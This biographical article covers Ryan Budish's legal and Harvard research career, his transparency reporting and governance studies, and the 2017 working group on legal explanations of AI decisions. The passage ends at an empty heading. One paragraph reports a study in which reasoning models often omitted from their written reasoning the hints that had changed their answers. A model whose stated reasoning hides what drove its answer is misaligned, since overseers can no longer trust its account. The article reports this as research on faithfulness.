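# Ryan Budish: from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to AI public policy at Meta

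## Ryan Budish's career in law, research and public policy

Ryan Budish is an American lawyer who has worked on internet policy and the governance of artificial intelligence. He spent most of his documented career at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, which he joined as a fellow in 2011 and where he rose to assistant research director. His projects there dealt with internet censorship, government requests for user data, the groups that govern the internet and, later, AI. His most recent reported move was to public policy work on AI at Meta, but no known document confirms it.

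### Education and legal practice

The fullest biography of Budish is an undated one on LittleSis, a public database of links between influential people and organisations. It lists a bachelor's degree with High Honors from Swarthmore College and a cum laude law degree from Harvard, where he helped edit the *Harvard Law Review*. *Ryan Budish*, a contributor profile on the law and national security website Lawfare, also gives the Harvard details but not the Swarthmore degree, for which LittleSis is the only source. Neither biography gives a year of graduation.

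Budish then held two legal jobs before he came to Harvard in 2011. He clerked for Judge Karen Nelson Moore of the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Such clerks research cases for one judge and usually help draft opinions. He was also an associate, a lawyer below the rank of partner, at Covington & Burling in Washington, where he worked on privacy, media, technology and health care. The order of the two jobs given here is a guess, though graduates usually clerk first.

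*Ryan Budish*, an undated profile on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists the same two jobs in almost the same words as LittleSis. Both sites probably took the wording from one text that Budish or his employer supplied, so the match is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### At the Berkman Klein Center

The centre that Budish joined dates from 1996, when studying the internet's effects on society was "both novel and niche", as its faculty director wrote in the Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025). It was called the Berkman Center until 2016. Harvard DASH's *Budish, Ryan*, the university repository's list of his work, shows the old name as the publisher of a 2015 paper on governance groups and the new name as the publisher of a 2016 guide for companies.

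The Berkman Klein Center is a research centre that often gets involved in policy. *Urs Gasser to embark on new role across the Atlantic* (2021), its farewell notice for the executive director who led it for most of Budish's time there, describes the range of its work. Under Gasser, the centre built a worldwide network of more than a hundred internet research centres and helped start new organisations such as the Digital Public Library of America. Its members dealt with the recording and social media industries, standards bodies, US intelligence agencies and the United Nations. Although a farewell notice is bound to flatter, Budish's own record fits this description, as the OECD's *Ryan Budish* profile credits him with contributions to OECD and UN work on AI.

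Budish's first posts were fellow and project director of Herdict, a service that used reports from the public to show which websites people could reach. He still held both in 2014, when he took part in Cyber Dialogue, a Canadian forum on internet policy. He had recently been researching transparency reports, in which companies disclose how often governments ask for their users' data. According to LittleSis, he also wrote about wearable technology for *The Atlantic* and about government surveillance for both *The Atlantic* and *The Guardian*.

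The next two promotions are harder to date. LittleSis lists him as a senior researcher at the "Berkman Center", an old name that suggests he got the post between 2014 and 2016, although biographies can keep an old name for years. By 6 January 2020 he was assistant research director, his title on a teaching case of that date in Harvard DASH. He wrote the case, about a start-up that made synthetic voices, with Rachel Gordon of the Harvard Law School Library.

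As an assistant research director, Budish led initiatives on cybersecurity, AI, internet censorship, surveillance and multistakeholder governance, according to Lawfare. In multistakeholder governance, governments, companies, civil society and experts make rules or coordinate together. Harvard DASH lists eight of his publications from 2015 to 2020, including two guides to transparency reporting, a handbook for people who lead governance groups, a briefing on privacy and cybersecurity, and an open letter to Massachusetts legislators about statistical risk scores in criminal justice. Most were written for people who had something to decide or build, with academics as a secondary audience.

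All eight works have co-authors. Gasser co-wrote five of them, and Budish's name comes first on only two, the handbook and a 2018 paper on how one country's encryption policy affects others. The order of names is a poor guide to who did what, since the eleven names on the open letter are alphabetical. Unless a source identifies his contribution, crediting the group is the fair choice.

Much of this work concerns "algorithmic transparency and accountability," which the OECD's *Ryan Budish* profile lists among his research areas. The two concepts differ, though people often use the words interchangeably. Accountability means that a decision-maker must answer for a decision and that others can correct or sanction it. Transparency can help with the first part without helping with the second. If a court publishes the formula behind the scores it uses to set bail, it becomes more transparent, but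 a defendant who has no way to contest a wrong score is no better off.

According to the OECD profile, Budish also worked on a review of the accountability mechanisms of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. The review was for the NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that then oversaw ICANN, and dealt with who could correct ICANN if it went wrong.

### The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative

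In 2017 the centre took on a much larger role in AI. On 10 January a group of donors announced a $27 million fund to bring the humanities and social sciences into AI development. The announcement, Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), named the two centres as the fund's founding academic institutions. Their joint project became known as the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. Its stated purpose was for automation and machine learning to be researched, developed and deployed in a way that "vindicates social values of fairness, human autonomy, and justice".

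The technology news site GeekWire reported that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network each put in $10 million, the Knight Foundation $5 million, and the investor James Pallotta and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation $1 million each. A later evaluation by Etulain, Barry and Horváth, of the research firm Caribou Digital, gives a total of $26 million, which is $1 million less than the sum of GeekWire's figures, and does not list Pallotta as a donor. It is unclear whether his $1 million ever arrived.

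The initiative was part research programme and part grant-maker. In its first round, it committed $7.6 million to nine organisations, with an early focus on media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*. Between 2017 and 2022 it awarded about $23 million to 39 institutions. The two anchors received about $14.5 million, over 60% of the total, according to Etulain and colleagues, with Berkman Klein funded for three years and the Media Lab for two. Another $8.1 million went in 29 grants to organisations that the initiative's director, Tim Hwang, or the anchors found through their own networks. An open competition on AI and the news accounted for the remaining $750,000.

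Etulain and colleagues counted more than 250 publications and over a dozen products from the funding. One in three grantees gave examples of informing officials or companies, and one in four linked their work to explicit changes in policy or practice. The public-sector changes were all local ones in the United States, such as Massachusetts restrictions on face surveillance. Much of this evidence is the grantees' own testimony from a survey and interviews, and they have reason to overstate their influence. But grantees said their influence on technology companies may be underreported. The evaluators found that industry staff were harder to engage than officials and less likely to say that a grantee's work had informed them.

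Gasser co-led the initiative, according to Privacy Conference 2018's *Urs Gasser*. Budish's biographies don't list a post in it for him. He is connected to it through his employer, his frequent co-author and his subject, since he was also working on AI by then and in 2017 co-wrote a working group paper on explanation as a way to hold AI systems to account. These links place him in the same circle but don't show that he was one of the initiative's leaders.

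### The "Executive Director" heading

The OECD's *Ryan Budish* profile is headed "Executive Director, Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society", but its first sentence describes him as an assistant research director. The heading would make sense if he had run the centre at some point after Gasser, so it is worth checking who has led it since.

Gasser held the post for twelve years and stepped down in the summer of 2021. The managing director, Elisabeth Sylvan, led the centre during the search for a successor, and Susan Hendrickson took over in February 2022, according to Harvard Law School's *Berkman Klein Center welcomes Susan Hendrickson as executive director*. Hendrickson moved to a fellowship in June 2023, and Sylvan became interim executive director while the board looked for a permanent one (Berkman Klein Center, *Berkman Klein's Sue Hendrickson Becomes First Global Technology Governance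 Fellow*, 2023). The Berkman Klein Center (2025) gave late July 2025 as the start date for the permanent director, Alex Pascal, a former White House adviser. Pascal was still executive director in June 2026, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Meet BKC's New Managing Director* (2026).

This leaves almost no period in which Budish could have held the job. The only uncertain period is the two years after June 2023, because Sylvan may not have stayed in the interim post until Pascal arrived. Nothing connects Budish with the job in those years, and the profile's own text contradicts its heading, so the heading is almost certainly a mistake.

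### The move to Meta

The evidence for Budish's move to Meta is far weaker than the evidence for his work at Harvard. No event biography, participant list or statement by Budish has turned up that names Meta as his employer. LittleSis, Lawfare and the OECD all describe him as staff at the Harvard centre. His title, team and start date at Meta are undocumented, as are whether he still works there and when he left his Harvard post, which he held in January 2020.

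This is only weak evidence against the move, because many people who work on policy inside companies have no public profile, and their biographies on other sites go out of date. But no document supports the report that he moved, so it is not a safe basis for more specific claims about his job.

Public policy staff at a technology company deal with the people who make and enforce the rules the company must follow, and they share what they learn with the people who build its products. According to Meta's profile *Erin Egan*, Egan leads the company's global privacy and data policy team, works with regulators, advocates and academics so that Meta's products take account of their input, and helps shape legislation on the use of data, including for AI. Some policy work involves writing internal rules. Erica Finkle, Meta's director of AI policy, has developed company commitments and policy approaches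 on AI, privacy and protections for young people, according to *Erica Finkle*, a profile from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. Neither profile mentions Budish, and his duties may have been quite different.

Academic authors put their names to their own conclusions, whereas policy staff present their employer's position. Meta's statements on AI regulation therefore don't show what Budish himself thinks.

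His current tie to Harvard is also uncertain. In April 2026, the Berkman Klein Center's *Governance of Technology & the Internet*, a directory of people and projects on that topic, listed him as an "Affiliate" without dates or an employer. Affiliates can hold jobs elsewhere, as Jessica Fjeld does in managing the De|Center, so he could also work at Meta, but the listing doesn't indicate that he does.

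As of 2 December 2026, the Berkman Klein Center's *People* directory did not list Budish. It also omitted Amar Ashar, Ana Andrijevic and Sidharth Chauhan, who are all listed as affiliates in the topic directory. Most likely, the topic directory is out of date and Budish's affiliation has ended, but neither directory gives dates for the affiliation.

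## Internet censorship, government data requests and governance groups

### Herdict

Herdict was already running when Budish joined the Berkman Center in 2011. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain had the idea for it, and the centre opened the public site in February 2009 to find out quickly which websites people could not reach, and where. The name combines "herd" and "verdict".

The centre already had a slower method through the OpenNet Initiative, a group of universities whose researchers tested for blocked sites in dozens of countries and usually reported once a year. Zuckerman (2009) pointed out in *Join the herd* that this pace was little help to someone whose site a government had just blocked. The owner needs confirmation right away, to lobby the government or help readers find another way to reach the site.

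Herdict relied instead on reports from the public. Users who couldn't open a page reported it on the Herdict site or through a browser add-on, and later by email or Twitter. The software combined the reports into a live map, which visitors could sort by country, web address and date, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Herdict*. Users could also test sites that others had reported and report that they were accessible (Berkman Klein Center's *Herdict Web*).

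In March 2009, people across China couldn't open YouTube. They could see on Herdict that nearly 150 others in the country had the same problem, according to Harvard Law School's *Herd mentality*. By the eve of the 20th anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown that June, 171 users had reported Twitter down (The Christian Science Monitor's *On the eve of Tiananmen anniversary*).

Such figures show that users share a problem, but not what caused it. A cut cable, a crashed server or an office firewall leads to the same report as a government block. Comparing reports can narrow the causes. If users in Japan can open YouTube, its servers are working, and if users in China can open other foreign sites, a cut cable is unlikely. That leaves a deliberate block, but the government, a network operator or YouTube itself could be behind it.

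The number of reports also depends on how many people use Herdict, so a heavily censored country with few volunteers would look open on the map. The centre launched Persian and Russian versions in January 2010, which may have helped in two of the places where this mattered.

False reports are a more serious problem, because a government or a prankster could flood the map with them. Zittrain conceded in a talk that people could game the system, but said staff could inspect suspicious reports by hand, according to notes in Joho the Blog's *[berkman] JZ on Herdict*. Staff could check a few reports this way, but checking many would lose the speed that was the point of Herdict. The site also recorded the IP addresses of people who sent reports, which can help identify them and is a real risk for someone reporting their own government.

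Herdict was therefore more useful as an early warning than as proof, and its founders seem to have agreed. The launch post, CircleID's *Distributed Reporting of Web Filtering* (2009), presented it as a complement to OpenNet's tests. In 2010 Omidyar Network planned a grant of up to $1.5 million to turn Herdict into a separate non-profit, but the centre's page still describes it as based at Harvard, so the split probably never happened. The project closed in 2019. Its main features predate Budish's time as director, and it is unclear what he changed.

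### The Transparency Reporting Toolkit

People notice when a website fails to load, but they usually don't know that a government has asked a company for their data unless the company tells them. Google published the first transparency report on such requests in 2010. Many other companies followed after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in 2013, but they counted requests in different ways.

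Budish worked on this problem with Liz Woolery and Kevin Bankston of the Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America. The project began with interviews about how companies made their reports. Some companies had tracked requests in a shared email inbox, and others had left them to local offices. Many feared that publishing a report would attract more requests. In almost every company, one person had championed the first report and persuaded colleagues that it was worth doing.

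In November 2013 the Berkman Center and several partners brought companies, academics and civil society groups together for a meeting at the University of California, Berkeley. The Open Technology Institute hosted another on the East Coast in July 2014, with a strong turnout from academia and civil society. Participants identified a standard template for transparency reports as a priority, but writing one first required deciding what good reporting was. Woolery, Budish and Bankston (2016) therefore compared the reports of 43 US internet and telecommunications companies in *The Transparency Reporting Toolkit*. They published this survey in March 2016 and a guide with a template that December.

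The survey found that companies sorted requests differently. US police can demand data in several ways, with different safeguards. A subpoena usually needs no judge and yields basic records, such as a customer's name and address. A search warrant requires a judge to find probable cause and can yield the content of messages. Google, Verizon and six other companies reported each kind of request separately, while Microsoft and Yahoo combined them, so their totals didn't show how many requests were of each kind.

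Companies also counted the targets of a request differently. Apple counted accounts, whereas Snapchat counted "account identifiers", such as email addresses and phone numbers. Suppose police send Apple a request with a credit card number that belongs to three accounts, and send Snapchat a request with three email addresses that all belong to one account. Both companies would report the number three, although the Snapchat request concerns only one account.

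The template fixes this by giving each company one box for "selectors" (the search terms that police supply) and another for the accounts potentially affected.

| Company | Its own count | Selectors in the template | Accounts in the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 3 accounts | 1 | 3 |
| Snapchat | 3 identifiers | 3 | 1 |

The fix corrects the last column only if both companies hand over the data. For requests that a company doesn't answer, Woolery, Budish and Bankston suggest in their December 2016 guide adding the number of selectors instead of the number of accounts. If Snapchat rejected the request, its account figure would therefore go back up to three. The selector count doesn't have this problem, which is one reason to rely on it for comparisons.

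The guide also recommends that companies:

- publish every six months, with exact numbers;
- count an amended request as a new one;
- state, for each kind of request, how often they rejected it, found no data, disclosed content or disclosed only other data;
- report how often they told users about a request before handing over their data;
- release the figures in a spreadsheet format.

Its most important advice is that companies explain what they are counting, even if they follow none of the other recommendations. The template makes this easier with ready-made tables, a glossary and fill-in-the-blank text.

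Under a 2015 law, companies that have received secret national security orders can publish the number only as a range, such as 0 to 499, so no template can make these figures precise. A company with one order can publish the same range as a company with 400.

It is unclear whether companies adopted the template, and no specific company has been found that did. New America's *A Spotlight on Transparency* (2020) described reporting on government requests as an industry-wide best practice and said over 50 US companies did it. But 43 companies were already publishing reports in the 2015 survey, so most of the growth came before the template existed. The template's draft text credits the toolkit, so searching company reports for that credit would be a good test of adoption.

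Even if every company used the template, the reports would not show whether the requests were justified. The template also provides no outside check on the figures and gives users no new way to challenge the police for obtaining their data. But detailed figures can help others find abuses. For example, the guide notes that figures for each kind of request could reveal that police were using an order meant for phone numbers and email addresses to get the content of messages. Someone with power over the police would then have to act on that evidence.

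### The study of governance groups

The toolkit came out of meetings between companies, academics and civil society. Over the same period, Budish was studying what happens when such groups make rules or solve public problems. The resulting paper, *Multistakeholder as Governance Groups* (Gasser, Budish and West, 2015), brings together twelve case studies by research centres around the world. The acknowledgements credit Budish with coordinating the research and providing "extensive research and editorial support". He also co-wrote two of the cases, on water management in Ghana and fibre-optic networks in Switzerland.

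The centres chose the cases together, starting at a meeting in May 2014. They wanted public and private efforts from a range of regions and subjects, both inside and outside internet governance. The final list included the system airlines use to share take-off and landing slots, changes to Bitcoin's code, a new version of the Creative Commons copyright licences and the drafting of Brazil's internet bill of rights. The case studies drew on documents and interviews, and the centres compared their findings in October 2014.

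The project was meant to test whether best practices could be identified, but Gasser and colleagues concluded that no single model works everywhere. Their more useful findings are about which methods suit which situations.

Organisers of a governance group have to decide who gets a seat. The Swiss government wanted fibre-optic cable in every home but had no legal power to order it, so between 2008 and 2012 it held round tables, admitting only chief executives of companies that had already invested in fibre. The executives could make binding decisions, and they reached an agreement that sped up the rollout. Homeowners' associations had no seat, though some later gave presentations. The local utility companies knew less about telecoms than their rivals and ended up with fibre they couldn't fully use.

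NETmundial, a 2014 meeting in São Paulo on principles for governing the internet, was at the other extreme, with 930 participants from 110 countries and more than 1,000 others joining remotely. Some people still could not attend because travel funding came too late.

The right way for a governance group to make decisions depends on who has to carry them out. A Brazilian group that wanted to reduce spam couldn't force internet providers and phone companies to change how their networks handled email, so it had to persuade them all. This took longer than in countries with a strong regulator, but the companies made the change in 2013 and spam fell sharply. A German parliamentary commission on the internet only had to write recommendations, so it could vote when its 34 members disagreed, though voting pushed them to side with their political parties.

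Openness didn't always help either. The Swiss organisers kept their meetings closed because they thought companies would compromise more easily in private. The German commission's public meetings often led to political posturing. But the organisers of Brazil's internet bill of rights made participants publish their comments because they believed a complicated negotiation needed openness to succeed.

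Twelve cases can't show which of these choices caused a group to succeed, especially as the centres did not look for failed groups, which may have made the same choices. Gasser and colleagues acknowledge this and say the cases are not a representative sample. They also judged success largely by each group's own goals, which makes groups hard to compare. Some of the early funding came from ICANN, which had an interest in a favourable result because it is a multistakeholder body.

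Later in 2015 Budish, West and Gasser turned the study into a short guide, *Designing Successful Governance Groups*. The Berkman Klein Center described it as a set of "useful, actionable steps" for people who create or lead such groups. That description fits poorly with the study, which found no model to prescribe, so leaders would do better to treat the guide as a list of things to consider than as steps to follow.

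Critics' more basic complaint is that nobody agrees on who counts as a stakeholder. According to *Multistakeholderism* (2019), a workshop report from TNI, a research and advocacy institute in Amsterdam, the legitimacy of these groups depends on the term "stakeholder", which each group defines differently. Avri Doria, who writes on internet governance, warned that groups with only one kind of member have used the label "multistakeholder" to hide that fact.

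Gasser and colleagues chose not to define the term, partly because its meaning varies between languages, and studied what groups did in practice. This let them record openly how organisers picked participants, but it also led them to include cases to which Doria's warning seems to apply. One was an internet exchange in Frankfurt, where networks connect to pass traffic to each other. An industry association owns the exchange, and civil society and academics have no part in its policy decisions.

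### The encryption framework

Governments can also use multistakeholder groups to influence encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. *Encryption Policy and Its International Impacts* (2018), by Budish, Burkert and Gasser, includes standards bodies among six policy instruments, along with laws, government purchasing, persuasion, treaties and a large country's power over others. The paper came after a 2016 dispute in which the FBI tried to make Apple unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Americans had mostly argued about the domestic effects of encryption policy, and the paper offers a way to think about its effects abroad.

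Those effects can be direct, as when a government's policy changes what another government or a foreign company does. They can also be indirect, for instance when a policy changes how domestic companies behave, which then affects their foreign customers or rivals. The paper lists seven such pathways. It credits Budish as the source of the accompanying diagram, a rare sign of his individual contribution to joint work.

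India's dispute with the Canadian maker of BlackBerry phones shows the direct kind:

1. India asked the company, Research in Motion, for encryption keys so that it could read users' messages.
2. The company refused, and in 2010 India threatened to shut down BlackBerry sales and service.
3. BlackBerry was losing customers in the United States and Europe but still growing in India, so the company could not afford to leave and gave in.
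4. Within three years it had set up local data centres that gave the government access to emails and browsing data, though not to its servers for business customers.
5. India then pressed Skype, Google and others to change their encryption and privacy standards, with limited success.

By the time India and BlackBerry completed a deal in 2013 that gave India access to BlackBerry's service, the company's share of the Indian market had fallen from 12.3% to 1.2%.

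Brazil reacted less directly to American policy. The US National Security Agency had promoted an encryption standard that turned out to have serious weaknesses, and some experts suspected the agency knew about them. After Snowden's revelations, Brazil quietly stopped using some of the techniques the agency endorsed and adopted a German standard. According to Budish and colleagues, this helped Brazilian and German businesses and hurt American ones.

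To help officials anticipate such effects, the paper lists factors to check before they adopt a policy. These cover politics and business in the other country, that country's relationship with their own, and the policy itself. For example, an official could ask whether the other country's encryption rules are firmly established or still open to influence.

Probably no one can predict these effects well. *Decryption Mandates and Global Internet Freedom* (2016), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that people's forecasts of how other countries would react mostly reflected their side in the American debate. In *International Spillover Effects*, Jennifer Daskal likewise found that both sides warned about the global side effects of policies they opposed.

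The paper's own evidence gives some support to this doubt. Its estimates of what the Snowden revelations would cost US companies range from $35 billion to $180 billion. It also notes that Cisco's router sales fell by 10% after the leaks, but that fall may have had other causes.

A checklist can stop officials from overlooking an affected country or industry. Using the same one for every option, including leaving encryption alone, makes it harder to consider only the effects that suit one side. Leaving encryption alone can also have large effects abroad, according to Lawfare's summary of Daskal's essay. Budish and colleagues don't claim to predict exact effects, and they don't judge whether any particular policy is good.

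## Explanation as a way to hold AI systems accountable

The transparency reports that Budish worked on give totals, such as how many requests for data a company received. Totals are little use to someone whose bank has turned down a loan application because of a software-generated score. That person wants to know what the score was based on and whether it was a mistake.

In 2017 a working group at the Berkman Klein Center considered when the law should require such an explanation. Finale Doshi-Velez, a Harvard computer scientist, and Mason Kortz of Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic led the group, and Budish was one of its ten members. Its lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists met more than a dozen times. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz et al., 2017) concluded that the law should demand roughly the same explanations for an AI system's decisions as for a person's.

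### What counts as an explanation

A baker can explain how to bake a cake without mentioning any particular cake, and an engineer can explain in the same way how an AI system works. The group meant something narrower: an account, in terms a person can understand, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. It should also show how much a given input mattered, which means answering at least one of three questions:

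- **What were the main factors in the decision?** After a custody ruling, a parent may want to confirm that the judge considered the child's interests.
- **Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?** This counterfactual question helps when a fact has both proper and improper uses. The group's example was race in college admissions, as US law then stood.
- **Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?** A bank may rely on income, but it shouldn't weigh income heavily for one applicant and lightly for another in much the same position.

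### When society demands one

Explanations take time that people could spend on something else. New doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors don't, because they make fewer errors and their time is worth more. The group found three conditions under which society thinks an explanation is worth the time.

The decision must affect someone other than the decision-maker. People who lose their own savings don't owe anyone an explanation of their strategy, but an investor who loses a client's money may owe the client one. Knowing about an error must also be useful, such as by allowing compensation or a better decision next time. A casino, for example, gains nothing by asking a winning roulette player to justify the bet.

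Finally, there must be reason to suspect an error. The inputs may look wrong, as when a surgeon postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon. The outcome may make no sense, as when a self-driving car veers off an empty road. Or the decision-maker may have a motive to abuse their position, as company directors sometimes do.

All three are matters of degree, so a serious injury can justify demanding an explanation even if the evidence of error is thin. The need for suspicion is the hardest to apply to AI. A rejected loan applicant often has no reason to suspect an error until they see an explanation, but under this condition they can't demand one without such a reason. The group's partial solution is that distrust of a powerful decision-maker can be reason enough, which could justify requiring all lenders to give explanations routinely.

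US law follows these conditions in outline. A plaintiff generally has to show an injury that a court can remedy, and allege some wrongdoing, before the defendant must explain anything. The details vary a great deal:

- **Strict liability.** A manufacturer whose badly designed product injures someone must pay, whatever its reasons for the design. Its explanation is irrelevant, because the law wants manufacturers rather than customers to do the testing.
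- **Discrimination.** Plaintiffs usually need some evidence of intentional bias before the other side has to explain itself. In jury selection, employment and housing, statistics can be enough if they show that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender.
- **Administrative decisions.** A government agency must publicly explain a new policy. When it then applies the policy to one person, courts usually presume that it got the decision right and ask only that it wasn't arbitrary. Some national security decisions need no explanation at all.

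Doshi-Velez and colleagues attribute these differences to costs, social norms and some historical accident. They found more consistency in what an explanation must contain, namely whether and how certain factors affected the outcome. The technical half of the paper depends on this finding because it defines what engineers would have to build.

### Explaining one decision without opening the system

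The group argued that explaining an AI system doesn't require full transparency, in response to the common claim that such systems are black boxes nobody can explain. A court can learn why an official made a decision without tracing the signals in the official's brain. Similarly, an investigator can change an AI system's inputs and see what happens to the output.

Suppose a bank's AI system scores loan applicants out of 100, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 70 (all numbers here are invented). One applicant earns $40,000, owes $20,000 and has missed two payments. The system gives a score of 64, so the bank refuses the loan. An auditor who can't see the formula then resubmits the application several times, changing one detail each time.

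| Change to the application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | Refuse |
| Income of $50,000 instead of $40,000 | 71 | Approve |
| No missed payments instead of two | 68 | Refuse |
| Debt of $15,000 instead of $20,000 | 66 | Refuse |
| Different race | 64 | Refuse |
| Postcode in a richer district | 72 | Approve |

With another $10,000 of income, this applicant would have got the loan. Missed payments and debt also matter, but changing either one alone would not be enough. Changing both might be, since the score would reach 70 if their effects add up. An auditor who changes only one input at a time would miss this.

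The postcode row is a concern even though the race row looks reassuring, because in a segregated city a postcode can stand in for race. A system can then disadvantage one group without using race directly. AI systems can also infer age, gender and social status from shopping patterns, so deleting the sensitive column doesn't prevent discrimination. The group concluded that companies need to collect sensitive data to test for stand-ins, and that the law should allow this but forbid other uses. The EU has since moved in this direction. It had let only providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this narrow permission beyond them.

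The table explains one refusal, and the same bank might turn down someone else because of payment history. The group called this a local explanation. It should also hold up when circumstances change slightly. If the bank says that income decided the matter, and the applicant returns with an income of $50,000 and nothing else different, the bank should approve the loan. The group called this counterfactual faithfulness and gave it a form that anyone with access to the system can measure:

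1. The AI system takes an application *x* and makes a prediction *ŷ*.
2. A separate explanation system produces a simple rule for that application, such as "approve if income is at least $49,000". The rule makes its own prediction, *ỹ*.
3. The explanation is faithful if *ŷ* and *ỹ* match for *x* and for small changes to *x*.

If the rule and the AI system agreed on 93 of 100 slightly altered applications, the explanation would be 93% faithful, and the auditor would know which seven cases the rule got wrong. A regulator could set a minimum rate below 100%, which would leave room for more complex logic in the few cases that need it. The bank could keep its formula a trade secret.

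### The costs and the alternatives

People already understand terms such as "income" and "debt", but a self-driving car works from raw sensor data, and a hospital system may use tens of thousands of variables. Designers of such systems have to decide in advance which terms an explanation will use, such as "street sign" or "hypertension", and train the system on examples that link its data to those terms. Changing only one input is also harder with such systems. To find out whether a security camera system discriminates by gender, for example, a tester needs a second face that differs from the first only in gender.

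Designers also have to store the data from each decision so that someone can rerun it later. Doctors can usually give their reasons after a patient sues, but nobody can reconstruct the decision of an AI system that deletes its records. Lawsuits are especially difficult because the parties often learn which factors matter only after the decision. If a company never recorded age, for example, no one can check whether its other data served as a stand-in for age. Courts already have remedies for missing evidence, such as drawing conclusions against the side that should have kept it.

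This work costs money, which is harder on small companies. It can also lower accuracy if a company gives up a better model because nobody can reduce its logic to a few understandable factors. The group saw no point in making a toaster explain why the bread is ready. For loans, it thought society might accept slightly less accuracy to be able to check for discrimination.

Other tools work better than explanation for some problems. Statistics on a lender's decisions can show that it approves more men than otherwise similar women, a pattern that no single refusal would reveal. But they can't show whether the lender wronged a particular applicant. A mathematical proof is the strongest assurance, and it is why people trust encryption, but it requires an exact statement of the problem, and few people could agree on exactly what makes a loan fair. Explanation is most useful in cases like this, where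 the goal is hard to specify and the inputs may be wrong.

The group recommended that, for now, AI should have to explain a decision wherever the law would require a person to. Otherwise a bank could avoid its duty to explain loan decisions by handing them to software. A stricter rule would make developers pay for explanations that nobody legally needs. The group thought the standards for people and AI might eventually diverge. For instance, the law protects juries from having to explain verdicts partly because public pressure could sway them, and AI systems don't need that protection. The group also acknowledged that it had little data on what explanations cost, so the recommendation was provisional.

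### Objections

Lawyers value explanations partly because people decide more carefully when they have to give reasons. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, point out that this pressure doesn't affect software. It does affect the people who build and use the software, though. A bank that will have to admit that a postcode decided a case has a good reason to stop using postcodes. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that there may be some such effect and suspect it is small, but they don't measure it.

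Their more serious objection is that explanations can lead people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. They cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. A lender and a rejected applicant also want different things, and the lender controls the explanation, so it can choose a flattering one. Many of the charts that explanation software produces mean little to ordinary people.

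The best reply is that the kind of explanation the 2017 group wanted can be tested. An auditor who can rerun the loan application will discover that the postcode mattered, even if the bank denies it. But the applicant can't do this alone, so the reply works only if a regulator, court or independent auditor has the power to access the system and uses that power.

Language models make this more urgent because they can write a convincing explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. For the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and checked whether models mentioned the hints in their written reasoning. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and the rates for current ones may differ.

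This result is a reason not to trust a model's own account, but it supports the group's method. Chen and colleagues found the omissions by changing one input and checking whether the answer changed, as the auditor did with the loan.

A different worry is that explanations shift blame away from the people responsible. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue that a system that seems to give reasons looks like something that can be at fault, which draws attention away from its developers (*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, 2022). Blame can also fall on the person affected. If a bank tells an applicant that $10,000 more income would have secured the loan, the refusal can look like the applicant's failure, even if they couldn't get a raise.

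Much of the evidence Lima and colleagues cite shows that people blame AI systems whether or not the systems offer explanations, so the extra effect of explanations is less certain. The law can also hold the bank responsible for every refusal without waiting for public opinion. Lima and colleagues also favour firm regulation and agree that responsible use of these systems requires explanations. Their argument is strongest against companies that offer explanations instead of accepting liability.

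### The legal right to an explanation

The EU has gone further than the group recommended. Its data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case in which a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the person was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had actually used their data, and that a complex formula was not enough. It said that showing how different data would have changed the result, which is the group's counterfactual question, might be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

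*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask whoever used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They don't need a reason to suspect an error, so they avoid the problem a rejected loan applicant would face under the group's conditions, of needing an explanation to find the grounds for requesting one.

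AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, so the article could cover the loan example. But the article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that it matters only when the GDPR doesn't provide one. It is therefore most useful where a person made the final decision with AI's help, since the GDPR right mainly concerns fully automated decisions.

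The consumer group BEUC, which campaigned for the article, wants explanations that let people challenge decisions effectively (*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026). The article doesn't expressly require an answer to the counterfactual question, though that answer is often what a challenger most needs.

Even the start date is open to argument. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main rules for systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, but the delay covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the August date probably stands. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that nobody can use the right until December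 2027.

### The Massachusetts letter

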